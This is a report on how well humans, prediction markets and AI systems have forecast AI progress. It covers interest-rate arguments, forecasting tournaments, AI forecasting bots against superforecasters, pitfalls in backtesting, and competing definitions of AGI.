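Ordinary financial markets also contain forecasts, and they are far larger than prediction markets. Leech and Yagudin point out that Russian shares crashed a week before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On 18 February, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. This is one striking case chosen in hindsight, but it suggests checking ordinary asset prices as well as contracts written for the question.

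Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), named after the efficient market hypothesis that prices already reflect available information. They argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simple version of the argument is

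r = ρ + θg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is growth in consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 10% would give 11%, while growth of 2% with a 5% yearly extinction risk would give 8%. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

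The argument has several weak points. Uncertainty about the future, or fear of losing a job to AI, can make people save more, which pushes interest rates down. Government borrowing can push rates up for reasons unrelated to AI. Investors who expect extinction have little to gain by betting on it because they could not spend the winnings, though they could borrow and spend beforehand. Because the argument concerns economic transformation, low rates are also compatible with very capable AI that companies are slow to adopt.

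In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes, including extinction, were less likely. This is a surprising response to better AI, but investors may have had even higher expectations for the releases, and other news during those weeks may also have affected yields.

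Company spending seems to be evidence for the opposite view. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. The largest single project of the 1980s AI boom cost about $500 million over a decade. Companies that spend this much have a strong reason to consider carefully whether AI will be profitable.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about treating AI investment as evidence. Many of the biggest investors also make the boldest predictions about AI, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence. A company may also invest because falling behind a rival would be disastrous, even if it thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. A few very rich companies may spend heavily without much conviction because they have little else as attractive to invest in.

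Data-centre spending reveals little about probabilities. A company that sees a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion could justify spending $300 billion, and so could one that sees a 60% chance of earning $500 billion. The spending is therefore better evidence of how much computing power will be available in the next few years than of when AGI will arrive.

### Questions that suit a market

Prediction markets work best on questions that will resolve within about a year, have clear rules and a public answer, and interest many traders. Two examples are what next month's inflation figure will be and which company will top a well-known leaderboard, though the second is useful only if the planner cares about that leaderboard. Before relying on a market, a planner should read its resolution rules and check its recent trading volume as well as its price.

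If a question interests too few people, a planner can subsidise trading or pay a small group of proven forecasters. The forecasters are probably better when the reasons matter, because a market price comes without an explanation. For a distant event, questions about early signs that will appear within a year or two are more useful. A market can't help much with a question whose answer will stay inside a company, such as whether an unreleased model has a dangerous capability, unless an outside tester agrees to publish the result. Questions about what a law would change raise a separate problem of cause and effect, which a later section covers.

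## Who has predicted recent AI progress best?

AI specialists have usually predicted AI capabilities more accurately than superforecasters have, and both groups have usually expected slower progress than occurred. But these findings are based on few resolved questions, many of which measure nearly the same thing.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI, climate technology and weapons. Four of them were about AI test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

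| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score on this question is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Experts had given it an 8.6% chance, for a score of about 0.84. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but someone relying on either group would probably not have prepared for the result.

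The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, so they did not win overall. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more than superforecasters did from both AI and climate technology. Part of their lead on AI may therefore come from optimism about new technology, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate in those years.

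Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. A no-change rule would have failed on the AI tests because scores rose a great deal.

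Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. This improvement was several times the gap in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Pooling several people's forecasts therefore seems to matter more than choosing which kind of forecaster to ask.

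The organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results do not settle their disagreement about extinction.

### A better year for forecasters

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. The website AI Digest asked its readers where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group leaned towards fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five tests. OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time the survey opened, had just raised some of the starting scores.

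| Test | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

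A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. Forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. About a third also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five tests, 81% of the ranges contained it, which is very good calibration. This is still weak evidence of skill, since everyone forecast the same five numbers.

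Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Some did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasonably expected companies to train hard for a test they liked to advertise, and scores to reach the ceiling quickly, but progress was slower than they predicted.

Compared with the XPT's superforecasters, AI Digest's readers probably benefited more from a shorter forecasting horizon than from their enthusiasm for AI. They were looking one year ahead and most had seen o3, while the XPT participants were looking up to three years ahead. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did slightly worse on the tests than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

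Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Many respondents had argued that models would not invent new weapons threats, but the weapons rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with basic training.

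### LEAP's forecasts of test scores

LEAP started a few months later, and its early capability forecasts have proved too low. Murphy and colleagues report that in the panel's first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who also took part in the panel, found that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

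Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the same date. That was well above the average forecast of every group on the panel, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, came later and covered only eight months. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Todd had predicted about 6 hours.

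This time, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. Their median forecast for when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Since the previous summer, superforecasters on the panel had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance more than experts had. A rule such as "trust the experts on AI and the superforecasters on everything else" would already have been out of date.

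### The mathematics forecasts

The worst forecasts were about the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked its panel a similar question in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A Metaculus question that opened in October 2024 was stricter, requiring AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading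 human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems during that year.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned how OpenAI had found its approach. According to Fortune (2026), he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several AI models to reach a very similar solution to part of the problem. The dispute is about credit, and in both accounts AI did much of the work.

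On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day. In October, OpenAI had published solutions to more than 370 other open problems (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI publishes solutions to more than 370 outstanding math challenges*). Days after the Riemann hypothesis proof, Anthropic released another proof, which solved a problem that computer scientists had worked on since the late 1970s (Herbst 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

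A few people had expected something like this. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. A rival company produced the first solution 20 months later.

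LEAP's panellists knew of that statement, and those with high forecasts often cited it. Those with low forecasts tended to dismiss company announcements, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. A mathematician on the panel argued that a gifted student can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. That is true, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

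### Would LEAP's forecast have scored badly?

LEAP's 10% for 2027 looks much too low beside these results, but it may still score very well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait was more than seven years for the one prize already awarded.

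A solution published after 2025 therefore could not count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave a 2% chance by that date, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The Navier–Stokes solution cannot qualify before September 2028, and OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the median expert's forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, whereas it would have scored 0.81 under a rule that counted a computer-checked proof.

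The prize's rules do not excuse the other forecasts, because a two-year wait hardly matters for a forecast about 2040, and Alexander describes the 5% as the chance of AI solving a problem, not of the Clay Institute recognising the solution. Anyone who wanted to know when AI could do such mathematics needed separate questions about the proof and the prize.

### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

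Todd says his early forecasts missed partly because he often predicted something halfway between two trends. In early 2025, it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older rate. The faster rate continued.

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts suggest that its expert panel gave recent data too little weight. The median expert forecast about 3.4 hours for the end of the year. That almost exactly matches METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April. A doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, and METR had published doubling times much shorter than seven months three months earlier. Panellists may have reached 3.4 hours in other ways than by extending the old trend.

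When two trends are both plausible, a central estimate between them is reasonable, provided the forecast's range covers both. Todd's range did not cover both on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro.

The other mistake was thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds. The table gives a rough check of how much this mattered by extending the progress made on FrontierMath during 2025 for another nine months. The actual score rose from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026.

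| Score assumed for the start of 2025 | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

A forecaster who started from 2% and used log-odds would have done well. With a 24% starting point, the linear and log-odds forecasts are almost the same, and both are far too low. Linear thinking can therefore explain part of the error, but the choice between treating o3 as part of the trend and treating it as the starting point mattered more, and nobody could have been sure at the time which was right.

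Relying on base rates seems to explain the mathematics forecasts better. One problem solved in 25 years suggests a rate of 1/25 a year, which makes the chance of at least one solution within t years 1 − e^(−t/25). From September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. LEAP's experts said 10%, 20% and 60%. Their first two answers are about what someone would have said if they had ignored AI's progress and assumed that AI would be involved in the next solution. The agreement may be partly accidental, since some panellists were allowing for the two-year wait, but many who gave low forecasts cited the slow record of human mathematicians.

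Base rates are usually a good guide, which helps explain why simple rules did so well in the XPT. They fail when the process that produced the past cases changes. The record of a few hundred specialists working for decades was little help in predicting what 10,000 agents could do if they all worked on one problem at once. A forecaster using a base rate for AI should ask who or what produced the past cases, and whether AI is about to take over that work.

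### How much evidence is there?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but adds that some experts do not agree there is a problem. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and critics will naturally remember the one that happened and forget the nineteen that didn't.

How strongly the four AI questions in the XPT favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the questions are independent. If they were, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. That would be very strong evidence against the superforecasters' numbers, and would favour the experts' by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models probably drove all four outcomes. In the extreme case where the outcomes always occur together,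 the evidence is no stronger than the Olympiad question alone, which favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

LEAP's misses on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems overlap, because both depend on AI's ability in mathematics. It is fairly certain that most forecasters underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026, but much less certain that they always will.

### Forecasts that were too fast

An older survey, from 2016, had a better record. AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events six years later and judged them "just right" overall. So experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress.

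People who correct for past underestimates can easily go too far. Epoch AI found that forecasts of FrontierMath made before o3 were about 30% too low and those made just after it were about 10% too high. The Epoch AI analyst who reported this had expected the score to pass 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, partly because of o3. The score ended the year at 40.7%. The forecast of an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, mentioned earlier, was also too high.

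Leaders of AI companies have made the boldest forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's forecast as a miss. It also lists as misses Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and the forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. It had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only the forecast about Olympiad gold came true.

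Todd is less critical of the company leaders, and thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well". The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true four months late as wrong, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Neither assessment properly compares the leaders with the forecasters in LEAP or the XPT. The Ledger covers only a few predictions, chosen because they were the most prominent. Company leaders also seldom state probabilities, which a Brier score requires, or define phrases like "join the workforce" precisely enough to judge whether a prediction came true.

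Company leaders, like their staff, have inside knowledge and a financial interest in AI's success. Their statements are probably most useful when they describe specific work already under way, as Hassabis's did, and least useful when they give a date for AI's general superiority over humans. A planner could ask a panel to forecast the event a leader predicted, using clear criteria for it, and see whether the panel has good reasons for a later date.

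So far, no group of forecasters has outperformed the others by enough to justify relying on it alone. For test scores within the next year, the median forecast of a mixed group is a useful check on extrapolating the recent trend. More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.98 and 0.83, and if he does not, both will be below 0.01.

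## On which questions can AI forecasters replace human ones?

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on clearly worded questions that resolve within a few months. But many questions in AI strategy concern events a decade away, the effect of a decision or the progress of AI itself. On these questions, the evidence on AI forecasters is thin or unfavourable.

### How an AI forecaster works

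The simplest AI forecaster is a language model with one fixed prompt. Metaculus itself runs dozens of these "bots". Each receives a question, its resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. As prompted, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. It then gives a probability.

More elaborate systems divide a question among subagents, which are extra copies of a model that each research one part. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had read 16 websites and started three subagents, one of which was investigating whether air-cleaning equipment could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, the system gave a 7% chance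 and cited 212 sources. Its reasoning was that new treatments would have to work against more than 200 viruses, pass trials in time and be adopted by people who rarely treat a cold.

Most good systems also make several estimates and combine them, some by taking the median. The company Cassi AI gets forecasts from several models and has another model read their reasoning and produce a final number.

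Many builders then correct the result for past miscalibration, using the same kind of formula that Le fitted to market prices. They estimate a and b from questions that have already resolved. If a is zero and b is 1.5, a raw forecast of 70% becomes 78%. In a test by Metaculus, this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Together, these additions improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

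### What "likely parity" meant

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute generates the "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the two kinds count equally towards the overall score.

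*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores, on an index from 0 to 100, of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so answering 50% every time earns 50. A forecaster who put 68.9% on the correct answer every time would earn 68.9, so even the best forecasters are still far from perfect.

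In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best of them, Cassi's, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters' median were equally accurate, it would fall at least this far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute wrote "likely" because a high p-value can result from too little data as well as from equal skill.

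A straight-line extrapolation had predicted this quite well. In October 2025, the institute used one to project parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. LEAP's panellists gave later dates for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, a slightly harder test. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030.

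### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but several of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

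The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and update them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the benchmark was unfair to the models, because it compares a single model with the median of a group. Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy a great deal, so it is hard to say which side the design favours.

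Copying market prices is a bigger problem. Forecasters see the current price when they answer a market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with the prices, leaving out those with too few resolved questions. The price was more accurate than 442 of them, and none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. Neither was shown to add anything to the price, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how they would compare on a question that has no market.

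### Metaculus's contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), written for Metaculus, analyses the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then pooled the bot team's forecasts and, separately, the professionals' forecasts.

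The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the team of human professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 60%, the bots would score −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | p-value (two-sided) |
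|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

A score of −20.03 is like forecasting 57% when the professionals forecast 70%, and −0.26 is like forecasting 69.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. The gap doesn't show that the teams were equal either. A p-value of 0.935 with a gap of 0.26 implies a 95% interval from roughly −7 to 6, so the bots' true level could be equivalent to forecasting anywhere from 65% to 74% when the professionals forecast 70%.

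The best people still did better than any single bot. In summer, four of the ten professionals took the top four places in the individual table, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine in spring. Pooling a few good bots improves forecasts, but adding weak ones makes them worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for the site's ordinary users. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup, but describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

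### How answers leak into backtests

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often test a system on past events, a practice called backtesting. The system is supposed to forecast as if it were still, say, March 2025. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to pretend otherwise does not work well. Its search tool may also find an article updated after the event or misdated by the search engine.

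Even a small amount of leaked information can change which forecaster scores better in a close comparison. In one backtest that Metaculus reviewed, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. A system no better than the superforecasters could reach 0.108 by finding the answers to 3% of the questions. The developers detected leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread at random, a forecast that used ten results would have about a 15% chance of including one, though not every leak gives away the answer. The developers also ran a live test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

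Another system, by Phan and colleagues, scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. That score included a correction for miscalibration, without which the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Nobody applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not hold up on other questions. Backtests are useful for comparing two versions of one system, but showing that a system matches superforecasters requires questions that were still open when it made its forecasts.

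### Where the results do not carry over

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main table 50 days after it enters, while the forecast about colds will not resolve until 2040. Nobody has shown that AI forecasters are accurate that far ahead, though the evidence for human forecasters is also weak.

People disagree about how well AI forecasters perform when data is scarce. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" and that people will keep an advantage when conditions are changing. De Neufville used to give human judgement more weight, but now thinks that people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read Amharic election results for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville also says that AI systems have faults,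 including overconfidence, mistakes with probability and an inability to open some web pages.

Alexander notes that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. The AI systems' instructions may contribute to this. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice on most subjects, but it lowers forecasts of AI progress, which have usually been too low.

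AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, so a good score on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can forecast the effects of a policy well.

### What cheap forecasts make possible

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, so planners have had to limit themselves to a few questions. With AI they can ask hundreds. Suppose a ministry is preparing rules for AI agents and wants five forecasts about each of ten companies for each of the next six quarters, such as whether the company will report a serious incident. That makes 300 questions, which would cost $2,400 at $8 each. Asking them every week for a year would cost about $125,000, or about $22,000 at the $1.40 a question that the leading bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest spent.

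Linked questions also reveal some errors. If a system gives a 20% chance of an incident by June and 15% by December, at least one answer is wrong. Weekly forecasts can warn of a change, but the same system may give different answers to the same question on the same day. A planner should run each question several times at the start to learn how large a change must be to exceed this variation.

De Neufville thinks the main benefit is that decision-makers can explore alternatives. They can seldom decide what to do from a single probability. They also need to know what it is based on and what would raise or lower it, and an AI forecaster can answer such follow-up questions within minutes.

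### When everyone uses similar models

Hundreds of AI forecasts may contain little more information than one. If n forecasts have errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

Suppose a single forecast has a typical error of 10 percentage points. Averaging ten forecasts with uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error to about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces it only to 8 points, and averaging a thousand only to 7.7. Systems that use the same few language models and search the same news probably have strongly correlated errors. Some developers therefore look for models that make different mistakes. The developer of the best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring contest added xAI's model Grok for this reason.

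Agreement between AI forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When Alexander put the question about colds to Preseen's system, it gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%, but both may have relied on similar models and articles. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5–10% is better confirmation if she worked without AI. That is becoming harder to assume, because good forecasters have good reason to use it. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

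Shared errors matter more as more organisations depend on the same systems. If ministries, insurers and investors all receive the same 5% forecast for an event that then happens, few will have prepared. Markets may not correct the mistake, because AI systems trade on them and use their prices as evidence.

Another problem, according to Harford, is that people who get a forecast by pressing a button miss the thinking that goes into making one. Planners can limit both problems by using AI for the long list of questions and keeping people on the few whose answers would change the decision. Those people should write down their own probabilities and reasons before they see the AI's answer. Where the two forecasts differ widely, planners can check whether one side found a fact the other missed.

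## How can anyone forecast the arrival of AGI?

Every forecast of AGI whose date has passed was wrong. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. But this record would look the same whether AGI arrives in 2027 or in 2100, because until it arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Forecasters therefore rely on models of how AI progress works. They also disagree about what counts as AGI.

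### The definitions behind the dates

Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "general AI system". According to The Decoder, a single system must pass a Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields and be able to assemble a model car robotically. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. By November 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030. A few months earlier, Metaculus forecasters had a median of November 2030, with an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036.

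The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel uses a definition based on office work. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a system before 2100 at 80%. If one does arrive, the experts' median year is 2050, with an interquartile range of 2039 to 2065.

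Because of the "if", someone who holds both of those median views puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.80 × 50%, or 40%. Assuming the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance doesn't pass 50% until about 2057.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, usually predicts narrower milestones than AGI. Its "Automated Coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when the company would make the same choice about its research staff, even if it could hire the best in the world. Only "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is comparable with AGI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median date for the Automated Coder from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its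 forecasters.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast made | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | November 2026 | April 2030 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 |

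Some of these forecasts are compatible, since an AI system could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be a poor lawyer. Unlike the other forecasters, the AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Other forecasts don't define AGI at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count. The prediction will be hard to mark when the review marks its own predictions, as it does each year. It judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

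Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable by testing ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. A straight line through those scores would reach 100% in early 2029. But two scores are a poor basis for a trend, and the average can rise while one essential ability stays very weak, as long-term memory did.

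### The record over decades

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Over a third of the forecasters thought it was 15 to 25 years away. If people always say "in about twenty years", their dates contain no information about AI. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but they agreed when AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error.

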